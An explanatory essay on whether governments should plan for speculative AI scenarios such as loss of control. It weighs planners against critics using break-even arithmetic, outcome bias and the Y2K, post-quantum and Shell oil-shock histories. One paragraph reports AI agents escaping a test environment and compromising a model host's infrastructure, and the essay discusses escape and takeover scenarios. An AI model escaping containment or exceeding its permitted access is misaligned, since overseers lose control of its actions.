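# Planning for AI Scenarios That May Never Happen, and the Charge of Fear Without Evidence

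## What the argument and its critics claim

Scenario planning means describing several ways the future could go and working out in advance what to do in each. Armies, health agencies and companies have done it for decades, mostly for familiar kinds of event such as wars, epidemics and oil shocks. It has become contentious in artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the scenarios involve machines that nobody has built and that may never exist.

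Some people argue that governments need a plan for an AI system that escapes human control. Critics reply that one might as well regulate flying cars. They suspect that the plan is motivated by fear and will lead to rules. Much of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

### The case for planning

Set out as premises, the case for planning goes roughly like this:

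1. Nobody can reliably predict how the technology will develop.
2. Some of the possible outcomes are very bad.
3. Some responses take longer to build than the warning will last.
4. Planning costs little beside the harm it might avert.
5. So governments should plan for several futures, knowing that most of them will not occur.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, bases its version of the argument on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of "transformative AI" arriving within ten years, which the essay defines as AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is that its capabilities, and the good or harm that will come of it, are profoundly uncertain. The third is that a technology with military uses on that scale will inevitably need some government oversight,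 and the fourth is that governments will need years to build the capacity to provide it. The argument does not assume that AI will probably do harm. A preview version of the essay even included the assumption that the benefits will likely outweigh the risks, so an optimist can accept the case for planning.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they call for an "aggressive policy response". That conclusion goes well beyond planning, and it requires a very bad outcome to be likely, rather than merely possible as in the numbered argument.

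The argument depends mostly on the premise about warning time. Without it, a government could wait for the danger to appear and respond then. Winter and Bullock support the premise by arguing that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Closing Window for AI Governance* adds the example of the European Union's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass while the technology was changing in months. Unlike the time it took to pass the Act, the length of any warning is a guess.

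Winter and Bullock write that even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money spent on a measure, the remaining five percent would justify it many times over. A measure with a one-in-twenty chance of helping is worth its price if the help would be worth more than twenty times as much. They apply this reasoning only to measures that have little effect on innovation, because they consider lost innovation the only serious downside. The five percent figure is only illustrative, though the calculation needs a probability and the argument starts from the premise that reliable ones are hard to come by.

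The historian Michael Bess accepts that it is odd to plan for a machine that may be impossible. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) writes that "we don't know for sure" whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine. He would prefer that humanity not build one unless its makers can show that it is reliably stable and obedient, but he expects strong incentives to override that restraint, so he sees a need for a second plan.

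### The case against

The critics' argument also fits into five lines:

1. Scenarios are unlimited in number and cheap to invent.
2. An imagined harm is not evidence that the harm will happen.
3. Fear drives policy beyond what the evidence supports.
4. Rules made on that basis have real costs.
5. So governments should wait for evidence.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have done most to develop the point about evidence. They write that if they announced an 80 percent probability of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without asking what it was based on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say a forecaster can base a probability on a record of similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a trustworthy model of the process, as astronomers do for asteroids.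 They find neither for human extinction caused by AI, so they consider such probabilities guesses expressed as numbers. They also argue that a liberal state owes its citizens reasons when it limits their freedom, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the limits.

In a direct reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) breaks the extinction scenario into parts that have precedents: machines already beat humans in narrow domains, AI systems already pursue goals their makers did not intend, and capable species have driven less capable ones extinct. Multiplying the estimates for each part gives a probability. This seems to move the difficulty more than remove it, because each part needs its own estimate, conditional on the ones before it, and a large error in any of them carries through to the product. Tokson's other point, that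 uncertainty about a harm does not show that inaction is the right response, is harder to dismiss. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a related problem. The two call forecasts of AI catastrophe unreliable, but then make their own forecast that restricting AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely.

The premise about fear is a claim about politics and psychology. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, traces the idea of the runaway machine to science fiction and calls the doomsayers' arguments "unsupported speculation" in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. An engineer who blogs as prof serious worries in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026) that even an implausible concern, given enough publicity, can become a fixed constraint before anyone understands the scale or mechanism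 of the harm. Both writers mostly assert their claims and offer little to demonstrate them.

prof serious is more specific about the drawbacks of regulation. Some are invisible, such as applications that nobody develops and investment that goes elsewhere. Established firms may gain, because rules can preserve the existing market structure. Rules may also block the experiments that would reveal whether the danger is real, so that "uncertainty justifies restrictions, and the restrictions act to preserve the uncertainty".

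Critics differ in how far they take the conclusion. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, finds an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* prefers rules for particular uses and ways to redress harm when it occurs. prof serious proposes monitoring AI while waiting, through a technically expert observatory that would collect data, incident reports and near misses and pass them directly to bodies that can act quickly, in some cases before anyone suffers harm.

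The two arguments share one premise, that AI is hard to predict. Planners infer that one plan is not enough, while critics infer that nobody knows enough to write the rules. Winter and Bullock draw both inferences. The arguments conflict in their later premises. If responses take longer to build than the warning lasts, waiting for evidence means acting too late. But if rules drafted in ignorance do serious damage, planning has a large downside, at least when it means making rules.

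### Risk, uncertainty and speculation

A **forecast** is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score. A **scenario** is a coherent account of one way the future could go, offered for planning and not necessarily as the most likely outcome. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, treats forecasts as a complement to scenario planning, useful particularly because they let people track who has been right. Scenarios don't allow this, because a planner who describes an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory has not predicted that it will happen and is not refuted if it doesn't. Critics can fairly object that this is convenient for planners.

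The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. **Risk** covers cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. **Uncertainty** covers cases so nearly unique that nobody can assign odds. In *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, Spitz and Desbiey give a smoker's chance of lung cancer as an example of risk. Their example of uncertainty is a recession within five years, an event everyone can name but whose probability nobody can reliably state. They also quote John Kay and Mervyn King, whose 2020 book on "radical uncertainty" extends the idea beyond unknown odds: "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen."

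**Deep uncertainty** exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, applies it when analysts cannot quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence, and gives runaway AI as an example. The wider definition suits the AI dispute better because the camps disagree about the probabilities, about how a catastrophe would happen, and about whether preventing extinction should outweigh everything else because of all the future lives that would be lost.

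"Speculative" also has a precise use in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They apply it to a risk that may turn out to be zero, where further observation or research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the question. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals with disastrous results, in the same class. A speculative risk in this sense can still deserve attention, since the sensible response to YR4 was to keep measuring it.

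### Two meanings of "planning"

**Preparation** here means a measure, such as monitoring, research or a contingency plan, that improves the response to a future event without forbidding anything now. **Restriction** means a measure that forbids, delays or licenses an activity now. **Speculative regulation** is a restriction that its supporters justify by citing a harm nobody has yet observed.

Preparation and restriction can overlap. Winter and Bullock present their program as preparation that places negligible burdens on companies, yet the preview of their essay includes mandatory government testing of models before release. If a failed test can block release, the testing requirement is effectively a licensing requirement.

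Regulation can also stop being speculative once the harm it addresses has been observed. According to Jotwell's review of *AI as Normal Technology*, the paper's argument doesn't affect laws aimed at present harms such as deepfakes. Loss of control has also been partly observed. Over a few weeks in the summer of 2026, three developers and the UK's AI Security Institute announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). In one of them, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan finds that incident reassuring because OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the system to attempt advanced exploits, and the system finished its task and reported the results. Even so, a rule about containing agents in tests would now address something that has happened,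 unlike a rule against human extinction.

The **precautionary principle**, the doctrine behind restriction before harm, is a family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Weak versions add little to this and leave room to weigh costs. The European Union's version, as Winter and Bullock describe it, compares the cost of regulating with the cost of failing to regulate. Strong versions put the burden of proof on the innovator. Bullock (2026) writes that for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, this would mean restricting development until developers can adequately prove their systems safe. The familiar model is drug approval, but Carpenter (2024) doubts that it transfers easily to AI, partly because the harms are uncertain in Knight's sense and the regulated "product" is hard to define.

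Given these distinctions, people in much of the public debate seem to be discussing different things. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) wants a ban, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Kaplan, answering an earlier article in which Miotti proposed an international treaty, objects, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But Kaplan also wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. Monitoring counts as preparation, but requiring approval is a restriction, and a stricter one than Winter and Bullock would accept today. They argue for planning but reject a licensing regime modeled on drug approval.

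Narayanan and Kapoor favor early warning systems, more research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government because these help whatever AI turns out to be. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they define precautionary measures as ones that "restrict activity based on anticipated harms" and say that such measures need a stronger justification, but don't rule them out. Their position on contingency studies is close to Winter and Bullock's, and none of the four agrees with Miotti about bans.

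### The Collingridge dilemma

People who choose preparation over restriction must still decide when to act. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy who described it in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what needs controlling. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes both parts of the problem worse because it develops in rapid iterations, its workings are opaque, and it spreads across many sectors at once.

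Each side is right about part of the problem: critics emphasize how little is known early in a technology's development, while planners emphasize how hard it is to change course later. In practice, governments have mostly sided with the critics. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* finds that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little.

Rules also become hard to change, which complicates the planners' argument. The Centre for Future Generations expects the AI Act to be difficult to amend, and prof serious warns that early constraints become embedded in technical designs and can outlast the rules that caused them. An early restriction can therefore recreate the problem it was meant to solve, by locking in a choice before anyone knows enough to make it. Winter and Bullock propose building the capacity to regulate first and leaving the rules for later, because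 they argue that by the time the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

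## Why prepare for something that may never happen

It can be sensible to prepare for a danger that will probably never arrive, because accepting a small, certain loss may be worthwhile if it reduces a large, uncertain one. The arithmetic is simple, and writing it out shows which assumptions planners have to defend.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Preparing costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the loss. On average it saves *p* × *e* × *L*, so it pays when

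*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the break-even probability, *c* / (*e* × *L*). If a measure costs 1 and would remove 40 percent of a loss of 100, it breaks even at a probability of 1 / (0.4 × 100), or 2.5 percent.

If the danger's actual probability is 10 percent, the measure saves 4 on average and costs 1, for an average gain of 3. Yet nine times in ten the danger never comes and the money looks wasted. Even when the danger does come, the measure may not look like a success, because people still suffer 60 percent of the loss.

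Winter and Bullock's argument about a one-in-twenty chance of helping uses the same calculation but merges *p* and *e* into one number. A 5 percent chance that a measure helps could mean a 5 percent chance of danger and a remedy that is sure to work, or a 50 percent chance of danger and a remedy that works one time in ten. It is better to keep the two numbers separate, because knowing that a danger is likely doesn't mean knowing how to reduce it.

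A government is more likely to benefit from preparing if it prepares for several dangers at once. With ten independent dangers of this kind, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 65 percent. Preparing for all ten costs 10, and the preparation saves 40 if one of them occurs. The government therefore comes out ahead about two times in three, though each plan will probably go unused.

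That result depends heavily on the scenarios being independent. A flood, an epidemic and a bank failure are roughly independent of one another, but ten AI scenarios that all require the same technical breakthrough are not. In the extreme case, either all ten happen or none does. The average gain is still 30, but the government then comes out ahead only one time in ten. So a planner can't assume that preparing for many AI scenarios makes a net gain likely.

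### Testing the assumptions

The formula requires only a judgment about whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. In the example, a range of 5 to 50 percent is narrow enough to decide, but a range of 0.1 to 20 percent isn't, because it includes the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction estimates suggests that an honest range for AI would be at least that wide. One response is to choose by a rule that needs no probabilities. Maximin, for example, picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, while other rules limit regret, the shortfall from the best option in each future. Another response is to make *L* so large that even a tiny probability exceeds the break-even point, which critics have good reason to distrust.

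In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives some reasons why the probability of a catastrophe from superintelligence is hard to pin down. Any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence to discover, and people who think of a convincing route are reluctant to publish it. Nielsen still considers it reasonable to demand a detailed argument. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could explain which materials would split and how that would produce an explosion. Nielsen's reasons may explain why comparable evidence is missing for superintelligence, but they are not a substitute for that evidence.

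It is also hard to know how much preparation would help against a technology nobody has seen. If the measure in the example removes 4 percent of the loss instead of 40, the break-even probability rises to 25 percent, and preparing for a 10 percent danger loses money. Preparation can also do harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, discusses merging advanced AI development into a single project. This might reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but it could also make it easier for a few people to seize power.

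They respond to this uncertainty by favoring measures that improve decision-making in general, and specific measures that look good across many possible futures. That seems right, if incomplete. Officials who understand AI would be useful in a crisis nobody had imagined, but a detailed plan for confining one hypothetical machine might be useless if the real one worked differently.

Planners also tend to say that preparation is cheap. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, states that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". It doesn't estimate either cost. It asks major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which is a lot to spend on a danger that may not come. If the measure in the example cost 4 instead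 of 1, it would only break even on average at a probability of 10 percent.

Preparing for loss-of-control scenarios also leaves officials less time to address present harms such as discrimination by algorithms and AI-assisted fraud. Bengio and colleagues reply that this is "not a question of either/or", because present and future harms often share causes and remedies. That is true of incident reporting and outside audits, which help with both, but less true of research on a danger that only much more capable systems would pose.

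### What cannot be put off

In practice, the alternative to preparing is usually to wait and respond once the danger appears, rather than to do nothing. Suppose a late response could still remove 30 percent of the loss. The government would pay for it only in the one case in ten where the danger arrived, so waiting would gain 0.1 × (30 − 1), or 2.9 on average. Preparing now gains 3, which is only slightly more, and waiting also gives people time to learn more. But if a late response could remove only 5 percent, waiting would gain 0.4. The case for starting early therefore depends on how much less effective a late response would be.

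MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting to prepare would often be much less effective for AI. They expect AI that can do researchers' work to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. From the trends of early 2025, they estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

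Human institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In that compressed decade, the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

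They then consider an objection: why not build superintelligence that does what people want, and let it solve the remaining problems? For some problems they agree. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But they argue that other tasks cannot wait:

- Some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control whatever more powerful AI came next.
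- Early rules set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- Treaties take years to negotiate, officials take years to train, and political leaders serve terms that last for years.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it. After one has won, it has no reason to share.
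- Governments may need to change procurement and data rules in advance if officials are to have advanced AI advice when they need it.

Most of the case for preparing early depends on how fast change comes. If a century's worth of progress took fifty years, governments could negotiate many of the treaties after the dangers became visible. The argument from lead time therefore still depends on the probability of very rapid change, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider more likely than not this century. This objection applies less to the bargains, because they have to be made before the winner is known, however long that takes.

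Waiting for certainty before preparing has been compared to trying to buy home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. The comparison illustrates well how waiting can leave it too late to prepare, but insurers can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, and nobody has such records for intelligence explosions.

### Judging a plan when nothing happens

A danger that never comes doesn't by itself show that a government was foolish to prepare for it. A fair judgment depends on what the government could have known when it decided. People tend to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds no relevant information about the quality of the decision, a tendency called **outcome bias**.

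Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician chose heart surgery for a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both cases.

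That was a small sample, and each student saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap was larger, with ratings of 1.81 when the physician's operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The gap appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

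An experiment with auditors is closer to the planner's situation because it tests how people judge a precaution that turns up nothing. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 audit supervisors to rate a junior colleague. The junior had noticed that a division's revenue was rising while its staff and floor space had shrunk by about a fifth, and had gone over budget to investigate. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average rating was 3.26 if the investigation found an accounting error and 1.65 if it found an innocent explanation. A note in the budget file explaining the extra work made no significant difference.

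The supervisors gave the fruitless check less credit, but they didn't condemn it, since even 1.65 is above the point marked "met expectations". The lower score could still discourage the next check. The result also suggests that a government may not avoid blame just by recording why it prepared.

The **preparedness paradox** occurs when preparation prevents harm from a real danger, and people conclude from how little happened that there was never much to worry about. A health agency that contains an outbreak early can't point to mass deaths when someone asks why it spent the money.

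A danger that never existed and one that was averted can look the same to an observer. The worked example shows roughly how often each occurs if *e* is treated as a 40 percent chance of preventing the disaster completely, instead of a share of the loss. Out of 100 such dangers, 90 never arrive, preparation stops 4, and 6 cause damage. Nothing happens in 94 cases, but preparation is the reason in only 4 of them. An official who said after every quiet outcome that the plan had worked would be wrong about 96 percent of the time, even though the plan was worth making.

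Critics can fairly complain that this lets planners justify preparing whatever happens. If disaster strikes, they were right to prepare, and if it doesn't, they can say that either the preparation worked or the likelier outcome occurred. Nielsen points out that a strong enough argument for an extinction risk would probably lead people to avert it. That may be true, but anyone whose prediction of disaster failed could also claim that the warning prevented it.

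If no single outcome can discredit a plan, it needs to be judged another way. Planners can state in advance how likely they think the scenario is, what the plan will cost and what effect they expect it to have, so that others can check whether it made sense at the time. They can also let others score their record over many cases. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are proper evidence in a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveals what is in it.

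Suppose a planner gives each of many independent dangers a 10 percent chance of occurring, and a critic gives each 1 percent. If one danger doesn't occur, that hardly shows who is right, because the planner thought that outcome 90 percent likely and the critic 99 percent. But if the critic is right, ten dangers in a row are about 2.6 times as likely not to occur, and thirty are about 17 times as likely. Superintelligence would be a single event, so this test can't settle the main dispute directly, but a planner who also predicts smaller events along the way can build a track record.

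### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce computer storage by writing years with two digits, so many systems could mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s governments and companies feared failures in payrolls, power supplies and much else, and spent heavily to find and repair the affected code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion, including some $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion.

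Very little went wrong. The Senate committee listed delays in Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, problems with emergency calls in several places and degraded service from a spy satellite system. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange also had an outage. The true number of faults is unknown because companies and governments had little reason to report them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had found incidents in many of them.

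The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it also found that forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as elevators and industrial controls, had been far too gloomy. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had projected that 2 to 3 percent would fail. Testing in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Countries that did less offer an imperfect comparison. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy came through without serious trouble, as did small businesses and schools that had done little.

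Taskforce 2000's director, Robin Guenier, defended the spending soon afterwards in *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000). He wrote that large companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored the bug, even if their governments were less active in public. Countries that started early also paid more, because they had to work out solutions that others could copy. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies made repairs wherever they operated. Motorola, for example, paid for support that kept paging and radio networks running in Italy. The committee also says that many late starters switched to manual operation or set their clocks back.

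Quiggin finds these explanations inadequate. He argues that if people had to check vast numbers of devices individually, countries that started late should not have been able to avoid the danger by copying others. If copying did work, he asks why Australia didn't do the same. Some country had to go first, but that doesn't explain why so many rich countries spent so heavily.

Quiggin's better argument uses evidence available before 2000. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and some of them were badly prepared, but no critical system failures were reported in 1999. Consultants at Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would come that year, so the lack of reports implied a fairly quiet 2000. At Cambridge University, a check of systems across more than 150 departments and colleges had found no bug that would have seriously disrupted operations, even if ignored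 until January 2000.

This evidence should have led organizations to cut back. Guenier knew of no major organization that scaled down its project as it learned more, and took this as a sign that everyone was still uncertain. It could equally be a sign that nobody was reconsidering. Quiggin attributes the inertia to incentives. A manager who proposed repairing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money and might face blame or a lawsuit if something broke, while one who overspent could always say the program had worked.

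Hardly anyone checked afterwards whether the money for Y2K repairs had been well spent. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and published a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits. A US House subcommittee declared that the federal money had not been wasted, but Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) noted that the members didn't really know this and would probably not investigate. Without a proper evaluation, opinions range from Quiggin's to that of a columnist in Communications of the ACM, who suspected that 99 percent of the repair money was well spent.

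On this evidence, Quiggin seems right about many ordinary business systems. It is much less clear that work on critical systems was wasted, because Italy repaired some of those too, and Quiggin supports a vigorous effort on them. The break-even test applies to each repair separately. A probability of failure that justifies fixing an air traffic system, where a fault could kill people, may not justify fixing an invoice program, where a fault would mean writing bills by hand for a few days.

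Unlike superintelligence, the year-2000 bug certainly existed and had a known date, so people mostly disagreed about how much damage it would do. Waiting for a system to fail before repairing it was reasonable where failures were small and reversible. Planners worry that some AI failures would be large and irreversible, and the year-2000 experience provides no evidence about those.

### Post-quantum cryptography

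Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody had such a machine or knew when one would exist.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless invited cryptographers to propose replacements in 2016. It published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, when quantum computers were still far too small to break the codes in use. These standards rely on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe are hard for both quantum and ordinary computers.

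Lead time was again the reason for starting early. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca added the years that information must stay secret to the years that the switch to new encryption will take. If the total is more than the time left before a code-breaking quantum computer arrives, some secrets will be exposed. For example, if secrets must last ten years and the switch takes eight, the total is eighteen years, so a machine that arrives in fifteen years will expose some of them.

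Starting early also left time to find mistakes. In 2022 researchers broke two of the candidate schemes using ordinary computers, one in a weekend on a laptop and the other in about an hour on a single processor core. If governments had rushed either scheme into use, they would have made their systems less secure, and the preparation would have had a negative *e*. Preparation is also expensive. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to the new standards, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion over roughly a decade. That is close to what the federal government spent on the year-2000 bug.

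AI, like quantum computers, could threaten current codes. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that the two companies' AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards.

A defense built against one possible future may therefore be useful in another. That would fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's preference for measures that help across many futures, but it would be partly luck, since AI models might have found weaknesses in the new standards instead. The announcement is not evidence of when quantum computers will break codes, and calling NIST's program wise because of it would be outcome bias.

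NIST's program to develop quantum-resistant cryptography was already defensible in 2016. Shor had proved that a large quantum computer could break widely used public-key encryption, and cryptographers could test the proposed replacements by attacking them for years before anyone had to rely on them. People planning for an AI system that escapes human control have no comparable proof of what it would do, and they can test their defenses only on systems weaker than the one they fear.

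## Choosing a plan when the probabilities are unknown

The break-even test needs at least a rough probability. People who can't agree on one can still compare plans by asking how each would turn out in several futures. Scenario planning and Robust Decision Making are methods for finding where a plan works and where it fails. Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing a plan afterwards, and they can lead to different choices on the same facts.

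### How scenario planning works

Methods vary, but a typical exercise has six steps. Suppose a government wants a plan for AI that might escape human control.

1. Name the decision. The government might be choosing how much to spend on testing AI models, and whether to limit what companies can build.
2. List the forces that will affect the result, such as the supply of computer chips, competition between countries and the difficulty of making AI systems safe.
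3. Pick out the forces that are both important and uncertain. Anything already settled belongs in every scenario.
4. Build a few contrasting futures by combining different values of those forces.
5. Test each plan in each future and note where it fails.
6. Name signposts, observable events that would show which future is unfolding, and decide who will watch for them.

The third step is harder than it looks, because some events that seem uncertain are already on their way. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack gives the example that once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people can tell which towns downstream it will affect and roughly on what day. Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, thought planners should spend as much effort on finding such "predetermined elements" as on the uncertainties.

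For the fourth step, planners often take two forces with two extremes each, which gives a grid of four futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, shows a grid of nine that combines three expectations about human-level AI (in about five years, in about twenty, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Considering both forces together can change which timeline seems better. If safety turns out to be easy, people might prefer five years to twenty because they would have the benefits sooner, even though twenty may sound safer.

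The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which a handful of features of AI development gave 486 combinations, so the researchers examined each feature separately. Another study listed 14 features, which gave more than 15 million combinations. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four clusters. This made the exercise manageable but left the scenarios dependent on expert forecasts, which scenario planning is supposed to do without.

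A planner doesn't need to consider every scenario, though critics are right that the number is unlimited. Two futures that call for the same response can count as one. Shell's planners began with sets of six or seven scenarios and commonly used three by the mid-1970s. Managers then tended to treat the middle one as the best guess, so two became the norm from 1989, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive.

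### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces scenario planning from its origins in American projects on thermonuclear defense to its use by companies in the late 1960s. Its best-known pioneer was Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell similar methods to companies. Shell was an early client. A French school developed scenarios at about the same time. Wilkinson and Kupers write that the Americans came to emphasize how likely each future was, while the French emphasized what ought to happen. Shell's planners avoided both approaches and required only that a scenario be plausible.

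Shell had reason to look for a new method because the computer-driven planning system it introduced in 1965 looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue, although many of Shell's investments would last much longer. Wack's team presented an early set of scenarios to top managers in 1971. The managers found nothing in them to act on, because the scenarios set out the uncertainties without explaining what drove those uncertainties.

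The team then looked at what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain by raising prices and perhaps pumping less. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would earn more than it could usefully spend. No country had both a lot of oil and a strong need to sell it quickly. Wack concluded that a shortage was close to inevitable, although its timing was uncertain.

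In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios, one with a disruption in supply and one without. The most optimistic scenario required what the planners called three miracles. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every region at once, producing countries would have to deplete their main resource to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Listing these conditions made business as usual look like a much less safe assumption.

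Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and oil prices quadrupled. Shell (2013) later claimed that its decision makers had been "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". The company's planners had described an oil crisis in advance, but they placed it in 1975 and underestimated its size. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, had privately guessed $10 to $12, which was about right. Still, $6.15 was much closer than the highest price in a Shell paper of January 1971, which was $2.75 by 1975.

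Many managers listened to the warning without acting on it. Wack admits that in the months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were preparing for a disruption, and that the embargo itself convinced the remaining doubters. He does credit the scenarios with leading Shell to give its national companies more freedom to decide for themselves, because the shock would affect each country differently. Wack believed this helped Shell adjust faster.

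The same work contributed to an expensive mistake. In Shell's early scenarios, coal and nuclear power played a larger role in the future, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. It sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. It was plausible that nuclear power would grow, but that wasn't a good enough reason to invest so much.

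Wack's team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Advocates of planning for AI rarely publish such an estimate, though it would answer some of the critics' complaints.

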